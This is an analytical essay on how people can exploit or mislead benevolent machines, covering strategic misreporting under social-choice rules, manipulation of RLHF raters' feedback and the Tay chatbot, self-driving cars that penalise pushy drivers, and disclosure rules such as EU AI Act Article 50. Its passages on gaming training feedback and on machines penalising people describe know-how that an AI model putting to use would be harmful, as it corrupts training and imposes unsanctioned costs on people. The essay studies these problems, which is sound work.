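A benevolent machine has to find out what people want, and when it serves several people at once, one of them may gain by telling it something false. This is a second reason why good dispositions are not enough, and it applies even if people think no less of machines than of humans. A well-meaning human caretaker who used the same rule to make decisions would have the same problem. If the machine was already doing the best it could for the group, the others together lose at least as much as the liar gains.

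### The thermostat

Ann, Ben and Cleo share an office, and a machine controls the heating. Ann would like 18 degrees, Ben 20 and Cleo 25. Suppose each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and their favourite, so two degrees off is four times as bad as one. A machine that minimises their total discomfort will set the temperature to 21 degrees, the mean of the three favourites.

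Cleo can do better by saying that she wants 37. The mean of 18, 20 and 37 is 25, which is the setting she actually wants. She can calculate this false report by multiplying her favourite setting by three and subtracting the other two reports: 3 × 25 − (18 + 20) = 37. The machine is still well-meaning, and 25 would be the best setting if all three reports were true.

Now suppose that the machine sets the median, the middle report, instead of the mean.

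| Rule | Temperature | Ann's discomfort | Ben's | Cleo's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 21 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 26 |
| Mean, Cleo reports 37 | 25 | 49 | 25 | 0 | 74 |
| Median | 20 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 29 |

Under the median, nobody gains by lying. If Cleo reports 37, the middle report is still 20, and if she reports something below 20, the room gets colder. Ann is in the same position at the other end, and Ben already has what he wants.

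Using the median raises total discomfort from 26 to 29, because the median ignores how far out the outer reports are. If Cleo were ill and needed 30 degrees, the room would still stay at 20. If discomfort grew in proportion to the distance instead of its square, the median would give the lowest total. The machine also has to commit to the median before it collects the reports, because once it has everyone's true favourite, it could lower the total by setting 21.

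The median works here because everyone's preferences are single-peaked, which means each person has one favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a theorem about such preferences that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Moulin showed that generalized medians are the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pick an outcome when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. A generalized median adds fixed votes, one fewer than the number of people, to the real ones and takes the median of them all. An employer who wanted to save energy could add two votes for 18 degrees, and the room would be at 18 without anyone having a reason to lie.

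### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Many choices have no natural order like the one from cold to warm. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 published proofs that apply to such choices. The proofs cover any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, provided that people may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three alternatives can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular person always gets her favourite among the alternatives that can win. Under any other such rule, there is at least one set of rankings at which somebody gets a result she prefers by reporting a false ranking.

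For example, a kitchen robot cooks whichever dish the most people name as their favourite, and breaks ties alphabetically. Ann names curry, Ben names pasta and Cleo names soup, so the robot cooks curry, which Cleo likes least. If she names pasta instead, her second choice, the robot cooks pasta.

The theorem applies even to a machine with perfect intentions, because the theorem concerns only how outcomes depend on reports. If the machine has only people's reports, it can't distinguish someone who really wants 37 degrees from someone who wants 25 and says 37, so any rule that accommodates the first person's unusual need also rewards the second person for lying.

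Designers can only look for a way around one of the theorem's conditions. The thermostat case avoids one because people's preferences about temperature are limited in form. Another way is to use chance. If the machine picked one of the three people at random and set that person's favourite temperature, nobody would have a reason to lie, but the total discomfort would average 52, twice the total from setting the mean of honest reports.

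### Payments that make honesty pay

The theorem also leaves out money. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. Suppose that a point of discomfort is worth a dollar to everyone in the office. Without Cleo, the machine would set the temperature to 19 degrees, and Ann and Ben would have 2 points of discomfort between them. With her, it sets 21 degrees and they have 10 points, so she pays $8. Her own discomfort is 16 points, so her total cost is $24. If she reports 37, she has no discomfort but pays $72.

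The payment works because it gives Cleo the same aim as the machine. Her discomfort and her payment add up to the whole group's discomfort minus 2 points that she can't influence, so she does best when the group's discomfort is as low as possible. If she reports truthfully, the machine will find the setting that achieves this.

The payments that keep people honest can leave the group worse off, though. Ann pays $4.50 and Ben 50 cents, which with Cleo's payment comes to $13. If that money leaves the office, the three people's total loss is 26 + 13 = 39, compared with 29 under the median, which needs no payments. The machine can't refund each person's payment, because that would remove the reason to be honest. And if a dollar means less to Cleo than to Ann, Cleo can pay for a warmer office at Ann's expense.

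*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls payments of this kind "often impractical in real-world applications". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. One, output agreement, rewards a person whose answer matches somebody else's. That should discourage careless answers, but it also gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. A small reward also won't deter someone who badly wants a different result.

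### Assistance games with several principals

A machine could also learn from what people do instead of what they say. An assistance game models a robot that works for a person without knowing at first what she wants. The robot learns from her behaviour, and both of them try to maximise her payoff, so she has an incentive to teach it well.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that works for several people and aims to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Each person aims only to maximize her own, so she may gain by demonstrating something other than what she wants. The paper applies Gibbard's work to this problem. Suppose that the demonstrations themselves hardly matter to people, that the robot doesn't choose randomly, and that each person has a way of acting that is best for her whatever the others do. Then the robot must either let one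 person decide or limit itself to two courses of action. If the robot can choose randomly, this adds only random mixtures of rules about as unattractive as these.

They also simulated two people and a robot on a small grid, where the robot inferred the people's preferences from the paths they took. The second person did best by taking the path she liked most when the two people's wishes overlapped, but when their wishes had nothing in common, she did better by taking a different path to mislead the robot.

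One might hope that working out such a deception is too hard to be practical. A follow-up paper later that year, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that for a common family of learning methods a computer can do it quickly. If there are *N* people, the misleading demonstration should come as close as possible to

*N* × (what she would like the robot to do) − (the sum of what the others demonstrated),

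which is how Cleo got from 25 to 37.

### Making it costly to mislead

Demonstrations have an advantage over words because people have to experience the results of what they demonstrate. If the thermostat learned from the temperatures people chose when they were alone in the office, Cleo could teach it to choose 37 degrees only by sitting in a room at that temperature.

The first of the two papers models this as a "bandit apprentice" game, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. Each person pulls levers that pay her amounts she knows in advance. The robot sees which levers she pulls but not what she receives, and afterwards it pulls one lever for everybody. Suppose that three levers would pay Cleo 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that the robot counts the lever each person pulled most often as her vote. To change her vote, Cleo has to pull a worse lever at least half the time. Over *T* turns that costs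 her at least 0.1 × *T*/2, and the robot's single pull can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. She therefore can't gain by misleading it if

0.1 × *T*/2 > 0.5, which means *T* > 10.

This protection weakens as the robot does more. If the robot were going to pull a thousand levers based on what it had learned, Cleo would have to take more than 10,000 turns before the same argument ruled out a lie.

A few demonstrations still help. Suppose that each person takes only one turn, the robot settles ties by lot, and Ann and Ben have voted for the levers that Cleo likes second and third. If votes were only words, an honest vote would give her a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for her second choice would give her 0.4, so she would lie. If she has to pull the lever and live with the result, honesty brings her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she is honest. According to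 the follow-up paper, making votes consequential in this way reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can pay from a third to a ninth. (The first paper gives a smaller reduction, but repeating Cleo's calculation for every possible set of payoffs gives a ninth.)

The follow-up paper calls an arrangement "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions rather than the robot's. Let β be the weight a person puts on the direct results of her demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, a misleading demonstration directly lowers her reward by at least β, and the robot's action can't add more than *M*. So when β is larger than *M*, nobody gains by misleading the robot, whatever rule it follows, even if the rule isn't a dictatorship and allows more than two outcomes. Gibbard's result doesn't rule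 this out, because misleading the robot now directly reduces a person's own reward.

In the researchers' grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100. A machine cannot meet such a condition if its decisions matter much more than people's own demonstrations, and people have the most reason to influence those decisions.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The researchers make the plausible but untested argument that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such things has consequences.

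Even honest demonstrations may not tell the robot enough. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ann, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only the first time she makes it, which leads her to also reveal her second and third preferences.

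### Raters who train language models

Developers train many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Raters who disagree about how the model should behave are in much the same position as the three people in the office.

Kleine Buening and colleagues considered raters who misrepresent their preferences when they label answers. In one of their examples, two raters judge two answers on qualities we can call detail and warmth. The balanced answer scores ½ on both, and the detailed answer scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about detail, the second only about warmth. If both are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 against ¾. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced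 answer appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total drops to ½, and the detailed answer wins. She gets ¾ instead of ½, and the other rater gets nothing.

In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can destroy nearly all the value of the result by exaggerating about a quality nobody cares about, and she may gain almost nothing from doing so.

The researchers also proved a worst-case limit for strategyproof training: with *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The compromise has a total of nearly 10, but a method that follows one rater's favourite gets about 1.

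The method they propose, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses the thermostat's solution and works like this:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much she values each quality, with a margin of error. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that fits her choices best.)
2. For each quality, take the median across raters.
3. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the margins of error.

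The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each quality independently. Real answers often don't allow this, since adding detail makes them longer. When the qualities are independently adjustable and the estimates are exact, nobody gains by lying. Errors in the estimates allow a small gain. With *n* comparisons per rater and *d* qualities, this gain is at most proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

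The loss in quality has a limit that grows with

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*).

The first term is the loss from using a median, and the second comes from estimation errors. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first, but each rater then has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. The researchers conclude that the loss disappears as raters and comparisons increase. Their proof assumes that the median of many raters' preferences approaches the mean, which is not true in general. If two thirds of a crowd want 20 degrees and the rest want 26, the median is 20 and the mean is 22 however large the crowd is, so a minority with strong preferences can keep losing out even as more raters are added.

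Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a simpler way for raters to manipulate the standard method, which is to overstate their preferences. They assume, as is usual in this field, that a person with a weak preference doesn't always choose the same way. If one rater picks answer A 60% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time, a model trained on both will give answer A 45% of the time. If the first rater instead picks A every time, the model will give it 65% of the time. In their model, overstating always benefits the rater, even if she knows nothing about the others.

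Once every rater always picks the answer she prefers, however slight her preference, no rater can exaggerate any further. The trained model then behaves as if it answered each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. This rule, called a random dictatorship, is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real human choices to calculate how much would be lost by adopting it.

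| What people chose between | Average lead of the majority option | Benefit lost, compared with the best total |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people are more divided, but still far smaller than in the worst case, where hundreds or thousands of raters could lose nearly everything. The worst case requires an extreme pattern of preferences that these people did not have.

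### Whether people would bother

Hardly anyone in an office would work out that 37 is the right number to say. Cleo also had to know what the others wanted, and the theorem shows only that she could gain by lying in some situations. These are good reasons to expect elaborate manipulation to be rare.

Crude manipulation is much easier. If Cleo reports 28, the room goes to 22 and her discomfort falls from 16 to 9. An exaggeration like this may not feel like lying. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were much more willing to turn a dial towards profit than to misreport a die roll themselves, and setting a slider for how warm one likes the office seems more like turning the dial.

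There is little direct evidence that human raters misreport strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers, but this is a theoretical claim about incentives. Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how often human raters misreport, and the calculations in the table treat people's choices as honest. Tay shows that misreporting can happen, though its pranksters wanted entertainment. A paid rater who is one of thousands has little influence on the model and probably little interest in it. An organised group with many accounts would have more influence and more interest.

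Even if lies are rare, that is not entirely reassuring, because a lie does the most damage when everyone else is honest. Suppose the thermostat accepts only reports between 10 and 30. If only Cleo exaggerates, she reports 30, the room goes to 22.7 and total discomfort is about 34. If Ann responds by reporting 10, the room returns to 20 and total discomfort falls to 29, the same as with the median.

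In some settings, people have no incentive to misreport. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a system that two parties shape over many rounds, and proves that in the long run neither can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports.

People may also stop needing to do these calculations themselves. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether language models can find a profitable false ballot, described in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* The test uses 600 small elections, in which a program checks every ballot the model could cast. They have published baselines but no results for any language model, so how well an AI assistant could advise Cleo is still unknown.

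## Designing machines that do not reward exploitation

The office thermostat was designed with the same good intentions under both rules, but Cleo had a reason to lie only when it used the mean. Similarly, designers can try to change an exploited machine's rule so that people no longer gain from exploiting it. This targets the first premise of Deroy's argument, that the machine cooperates whatever others do and people know it. Designers can also keep the rule and try to make people less willing to exploit the machine, which targets the second premise.

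### Cooperating on conditions

The simplest new rule is conditional cooperation, and the best results so far came from agents that roughly followed it, including the fair GPT-4 agent in China and the version of GPT-5.2 that announced its rule before playing. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against learning algorithms that either mimicked humans or maximised profit. Incentives, as captured by the theoretical threshold for cooperation, predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised profit.

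Other evidence is less encouraging. In the first ten rounds of Harrell and Traeger's experiment, the odds that people would cooperate were 2.53 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with a partner who chose at random. With a partner who always cooperated, they were 2.34 times as high, which is about the same. One plausible reason is that people have to defect to learn that their partner never retaliates, and many never tried it.

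Conditional cooperation also goes wrong when the machine makes a mistake. Suppose a person and a machine both play tit-for-tat, and the machine misreads one friendly move as a defection. The machine retaliates, the person retaliates in the next round, and they alternate defections from then on. With the payoffs Karpus and colleagues used, each averages 50 points a round instead of 70.

The machine can end such feuds by forgiving some defections. Let *f* be the probability that it overlooks one, and suppose that the two are certain to meet again. A person who defects once gains 30 points. When she goes back to cooperating, she loses 70 in the next round if the machine retaliates. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if

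70(1 − *f*) > 30, which means *f* < 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

If the machine overlooks a fraction *f* of defections, a person who defects in every round earns 30 + 70*f* on average. This is less than the 70 she would earn by cooperating as long as *f* is below 4/7, or about 0.57, so the machine can overlook more than half of all defections and still give selfish people a reason to cooperate. If the chance of another round is only 80%, the limit falls to about 0.46. If they will never meet again, even a machine that overlooks no defections gives a selfish person no reason to cooperate.

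### Rewards and penalties

Besides withdrawing its cooperation, a machine could reward or fine people. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small rewards and fines would close the gap between how people treat humans and how they treat machines. The researchers put 1,988 Americans into groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied the common pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. They told some participants that their three partners were people and others that they were computer programs. In fact every player was human, so any difference came from what participants believed.

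After each round, players in some groups could pay 4 tokens to reward another player with 12 tokens or fine them 12. The table shows how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines, given as a range that probably contains the true gap.

| What players could do after each round | Shortfall with supposed machines (tokens out of 20) | Share of chances to reward that players took: supposed humans / supposed machines |
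|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they saw only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 | |
| Nothing, but they saw each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 | |
| Reward | 2.2 to 5.9 | 73% / 47% |
| Fine | 1.0 to 4.2 | |
| Reward or fine | −1.5 to 2.3 | 46% / 31% |

Rewards and fines each raised contributions to both supposed humans and supposed machines, so the gap between them remained. It closed only when players had both tools, and even then a gap of up to two tokens is possible. Part of the narrowing may not have been an improvement. When players had both tools rather than one, contributions to supposed machines rose by 1.8 tokens, while contributions to supposed humans fell by about 1, though that fall could be chance.

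Makovi and colleagues think they know why combining rewards with fines worked. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to find out how little they could give and still earn rewards. They didn't do this with supposed humans, or with supposed machines once fines were possible. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. If their explanation is right, the fines worked mainly as a threat, because players used only 2% to 4% of their chances to impose one.

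No machine took part in this experiment, and a real one would need a budget for its rewards. It may also get less help from bystanders than a person would. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants decided whether to give a token to somebody after seeing how that person had treated a third player. When the person had refused to help a human, 16% gave, compared with 22% when the person had refused to help a bot, so participants punished unkindness to bots a little less. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* also reports that bots gain less trust than people do by helping others or by punishing those who don't help.

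### A car that blocks the bridge

A self-driving car cannot fine anybody, but it can get in the way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how a car could penalise a pushy driver at the least cost to itself. The name comes from an economic model in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then makes the best of it. Their example is a one-lane bridge with a car arriving at each end, where the car that is closer has the right of way. The calculation works like this:

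1. Write out the game as a tree of possible moves. In a simplified version with four positions for each car and ten decisions each, the tree has about 2.6 million nodes.
2. Set a cap, θ, on what the driver can earn in a penalty round.
3. For any policy the car might follow, work out the driver's best reply.
4. Rule out every policy under which that reply earns the driver more than θ.
5. Of the policies that remain, choose the one that earns the car the most.

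In symbols, if *M*(π) is the driver's best reply to the car's policy π, the car chooses π to maximise

*V*(car) when the driver plays *M*(π), subject to *V*(driver) ≤ θ.

Each driver in the experiment earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds it took. In the simplified game, the driver gets 12 cents if the car yields and 10 if the car goes first at full speed. To reduce her earnings further, the car has to stay on the bridge in front of her. With her earnings capped at 2 cents, it blocks her for 18 seconds and then drives on. The harshest penalty would be to block her forever, but the car would then be stuck too.

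Fifty-five people then played 20 rounds online against a virtual car. For 18 of them, the car always backed off the bridge when they drove at it. For the other 37, it also backed off, but it honked and then imposed the penalty in the next round. It went back to cooperating as soon as they respected the right of way.

Most participants in both groups tried pushing in. All 16 who did so against the car that never retaliated did it again, and one explained that the car was "completely submissive". Of the 31 who pushed in against the car that penalized them, 14 never did it again after their first penalty. The other 17 tried at least once more, but most gave up after a few rounds. The group that faced penalties didn't seem to resent them much, since 85% called the car's driving fair, compared with 91% in the other group. They were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73%, compared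 with 32%).

These results support both the second premise and the remedy, with some reservations. Without the horn, participants in informal trials didn't understand why the car was behaving oddly, and Cooper and colleagues could not separate the effect of honking from that of the penalty. Each participant also met the same car 20 times, on an empty road where nobody could get hurt.

### What penalties would cost on a real road

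A real car would sometimes penalise the wrong person. Suppose that five drivers in a hundred push in, and that the car detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other drivers. For every hundred drivers it meets, it will penalise on average 4.5 who pushed in and 4.75 who didn't. Setting a higher threshold for penalising drivers would reduce the number of wrongful penalties, but the car would also miss more of the drivers who push in.

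Even a deserved penalty also falls on other people. A car that sits on a bridge for 18 seconds delays the queue behind each vehicle, so the machine itself causes the loss described in the third premise. To penalise a driver the next time they meet, the car has to recognise her. That would probably require the company's cars to share a record of number plates, which means tracking everybody. The penalty would then fall on anyone who had borrowed her car that day.

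Safety is a bigger worry, because a driver whom a robot deliberately holds up may try something more dangerous than pushing in. Participants in the bridge experiment had no way to do this, and Cooper and colleagues left open how their penalty would interact with a real car's safety features. A car that simply takes its own turn, as Waymo's more assertive cars seem to do, responds much more mildly than one that holds somebody up, because it denies a pushy driver the gain without adding a penalty.

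A machine that can threaten people can also misuse the threat. When Cooper and colleagues removed the cap, the best policy for a car designed only to save its own time was to take the bridge first in every round, even when the other driver had the right of way. The same software can therefore protect a car that respects the right of way or run one that ignores it, and other drivers might find it hard to tell which they had met.

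### Keeping people guessing

A designer could also make the machine deliberately unpredictable, to weaken the part of the first premise that concerns people's knowledge. This works only in some games. Randomness changes nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and in Stag Hunt too much of it makes selfish people stop cooperating.

In Chicken, a machine that acts randomly can discourage exploitation, but it has to press on at least 60% of the time before a selfish person prefers to give way. If everybody then gives way, the average joint total is 128 points, slightly more than the 120 when people push past a machine that always yields. But whenever someone presses on anyway, there is a 60% chance that the machine does too and neither gets anything, which lowers the average total to 48. If more than one person in ten does this, the random machine produces a worse result than one that always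 yields. In this game a collision only means lost points, but on a road even a rare failure to brake could kill somebody.

Randomising the penalty is much safer than randomising whether the car brakes. In the bridge game, pushing in gained a driver about 2 cents and cost her at least 8 in the next round, so a car that always braked but penalised slightly more than one offence in four would have made pushing in unprofitable. If a company announced this policy and stuck to it, its cars would remain trustworthy in the sense that they do what the company says they do, although nobody could predict whether a car would penalise a particular offence.

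There is little direct evidence that unpredictability helps. The closest evidence is a correlation found by Wang and colleagues, in which people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. An agent that sometimes lies also loses some of the trustworthiness its designers wanted to protect.

### Letting people see who pays

Telling people whom the machine represents counters the second premise without threatening anybody. Many experiments did not give participants this information. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found no mention in 132 of them of what happened to the machine's earnings.

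They then ran their own experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. Participants made 30 choices between a division of money that favoured themselves and one better for their partner. Some simply divided the money, while others did so after their partner had let them decide.

| Partner, and who received its money | Choices that favoured the partner |
|---|---|
| A human | 29.9% |
| A machine, for another participant | 24.3% |
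| A machine, for its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information | 14.5% |
| A machine that kept its own earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine, with nobody receiving the money | 9.4% |

Naming another participant as the beneficiary closed nearly two thirds of the gap between how people treated a human partner and how they treated an unexplained machine. People who received no information behaved as if no human would lose. von Schenk and colleagues conclude from a follow-up survey that people fill in the missing information in a self-serving way, which suggests that designers should state who benefits.

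Showing people whom a machine acts for is easy and honest, but it doesn't always work. In the repeated games run by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, and in the 2021 experiments, people still exploited agents that were acting for somebody else. The remedy may also protect some owners better than others. People might treat a delivery robot that carried a photograph of its owner well if she was a student saving for college, but badly if the owner was a large retailer or someone whose face they disliked.

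### Looking human and passing for human

Designers have often tried to get people to treat machines better by giving the machines eyes, emotional expressions, humanoid bodies or women's hairstyles. Makovi and colleagues review such attempts and conclude that they have not been very effective. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites more favourable research, in which human-like design made machines seem warmer and people more willing to cooperate. Both could be right, because people can call a robot warm without giving anything up, whereas returning its trust means giving up 30 points.

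Giving a machine a face may not stop people from exploiting it, because they still think they are dealing with a machine. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes brain-imaging studies in which a region linked to working out other people's thoughts was active when participants played against a human, but not when they played against a known algorithm. An area linked to negative emotion also responded less to an unfair offer from a machine than to one from a human.

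People don't have to believe that a machine has feelings to treat it well, though. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment thought the fair agent much less able to feel than a human, yet they cooperated with it about as often. They cooperated less with the cooperative agent, even though they rated it above humans in its ability to act and take responsibility. Of the qualities participants rated in the agents, intelligence had the strongest link with cooperation and fairness had a weaker one, but participants gave these ratings after playing. Some cues also do harm. Cues that present a machine as female have had some success, but they rely on stereotypes, and Bazazi and colleagues found that people exploited AI partners with a female label the most.

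Making people think a machine is human works better than giving it a human appearance. People cooperated more with the algorithm S++ when they didn't know it was a machine. But concealment doesn't help if the machine's behaviour gives it away. The always-cooperative GPT-4 agent did worse than a human even when people weren't told whether they were facing a human or a machine.

Karpus and colleagues warned that disguised machines could lead people to treat each other worse, and a rough calculation shows how. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. Suppose that half of the strangers people meet online are machines, and that people who can't tell which are which cooperate with all of them at the average rate of 42.5%. Cooperation with humans then falls by 6.5 percentage points and cooperation with machines rises by the same amount, so the total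 is unchanged. Disguise also deceives people about what they are dealing with, which a trustworthy machine could hardly do and which disclosure rules may forbid.

### Walking away

Refusing to deal is the gentlest way to stop cooperating. In the Trust game, a machine can refuse to deal again with anyone who has cheated it once. A person then does better by returning the machine's trust if the chance of meeting again is at least 43%, the same threshold as with a partner who never forgives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This works only if the machine can recognise the person and offers something they want and can't easily get elsewhere.

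In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The company developed the feature mainly because it was unsure whether such models might have welfare to protect. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it continued to respond.

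Ending an abusive conversation is a weak deterrent. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* notes that a user can usually start a new chat straight away, or edit an earlier message and try again. Because the user can return as a stranger, they don't risk losing future interactions. Account penalties would create that risk. A usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty to Anthropic's models. The company's broader policy already allows it to restrict or suspend accounts, though Anthropic says that ending the conversation will remain its main response.

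Insulting a chatbot is also different from exploiting it, since insults usually gain the user nothing and harm nobody else. A shop's agent would need to be able to stop dealing with a customer who was haggling it into a loss, but it might then turn away honest customers who were only persistent. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has a more general worry about Anthropic's approach. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes him as arguing that an AI that believes it may be conscious and entitled to rights may be impossible to control.

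### Would a wiser machine need any of this?

The fourth premise is that good dispositions do not by themselves prevent exploitation. The main objection is that a benevolent and competent machine would find the remedy itself. Like the car at the bridge, it would predict how people would respond to each strategy, but it would choose the strategy with the best results for everybody rather than for itself. If it predicted that unconditional cooperation would bring 100 points a round and conditional cooperation 140, it would cooperate conditionally.

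This is a good answer to anyone who thinks kindness requires being a pushover. It also shows that dispositions matter, because foresight without benevolence produced the car that always takes the bridge first. But a machine can foresee exploitation perfectly and still be unable to prevent it.

One difficulty is committing to punish exploitation, as it was for Buchanan's Samaritan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliating against a defector takes 40 points off the joint total, and each later exploitation this prevents adds 40. A machine that aims to maximize the joint total should therefore retaliate only if this prevents at least one future exploitation on average. Retaliating against a driver it will never meet again, with nobody watching, prevents none, and the driver can work out that the machine has no reason to retaliate.

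The machine's designers could bind it to retaliate anyway. That might well be the wisest choice, and the machine might even recommend it, but the binding would then be deterring exploitation that the machine's good disposition could not. Binding the machine would also make mistakes harder to correct. Terrucha, Domingos and Suchon had people play a group game through agents they had programmed beforehand. People who delegated contributed more to the public good, but they were no more successful. Some groups narrowly missed the target, which the researchers attributed to small errors in the agents' programs that nobody could correct once the game had begun.

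The machine may also be forbidden to penalise anybody. A car has to brake for a person who steps out in front of it, even if that teaches her to do it again, and a company may forbid its AI assistant to refuse a paying customer. The objector can fairly reply that the fault then lies with the restriction, but this concedes Deroy's point that fixing the AI is not enough. Some of these restrictions are also worth having, because nobody can yet verify that a machine that punishes people for the common good has judged that good correctly.

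Finally, the best strategy for everybody may leave much exploitation in place. In the Trust experiment, a machine that weighted everyone's points equally would have kept trusting people even if it had correctly predicted that only 34% of them would return its trust. A polite car would likewise keep giving way if every available penalty delayed more innocent drivers than it helped.

That result depends on what benevolence includes. Suppose the machine gives no weight to points that people gain by abusing its trust. An abused trust is then worth nothing and a returned one is worth 140. Trusting averages about 48, less than the 60 from refusing to deal, so the machine should refuse. Both machines are benevolent and have perfect foresight, but only the first counts a cheat's winnings as a benefit.

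Much of the dispute is therefore about what "benevolent" means. If it means aiming at people's good, as Deroy's argument requires, benevolence is clearly not enough. Adding foresight helps in repeated dealings, because the machine can make its future cooperation depend on how people treat it. If "benevolent" also includes the power to commit, permission to penalise and a correct view of whose gains should count, the objection comes close to being true by definition. But developers cannot supply all of that by improving the machine's aims. Somebody still has to decide whether the car may refuse to give way, and how many innocent drivers it may delay by doing so.

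## Laws and norms for people who deal with machines

In the summary of their 2021 paper, Karpus and colleagues called for "better human-centered policies" as well as smarter machines, but they proposed almost none. They wondered whether machines might legitimately pass as human in some settings, and otherwise asked policymakers to think ahead about how people will treat AI agents. A policy that answers their call has to change how people behave, since the machines in their argument already behave well. Most AI rules that legislators and regulators have made since then govern what companies do.

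### Telling people that they are facing a machine

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the encounter between people and machines. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems which deal directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the first contact at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The only part of Article 50 it delayed was the requirement that systems add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, and companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the duty to tell people has no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's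 worldwide turnover.

Under European Commission guidelines (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". A company can leave the notice out only where an average person would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with AI. This exception covers a coding tool sold only to professional developers but not a help-desk chatbot. The guidelines give no example involving cars, but they treat visible machinery as a sign that someone is obviously dealing with AI, so a car with an empty driver's seat would probably qualify.

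(The guidelines had an odd legal status for a while. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. By 5 November the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed every official EU language except Romanian. The duty itself does not depend on them.)

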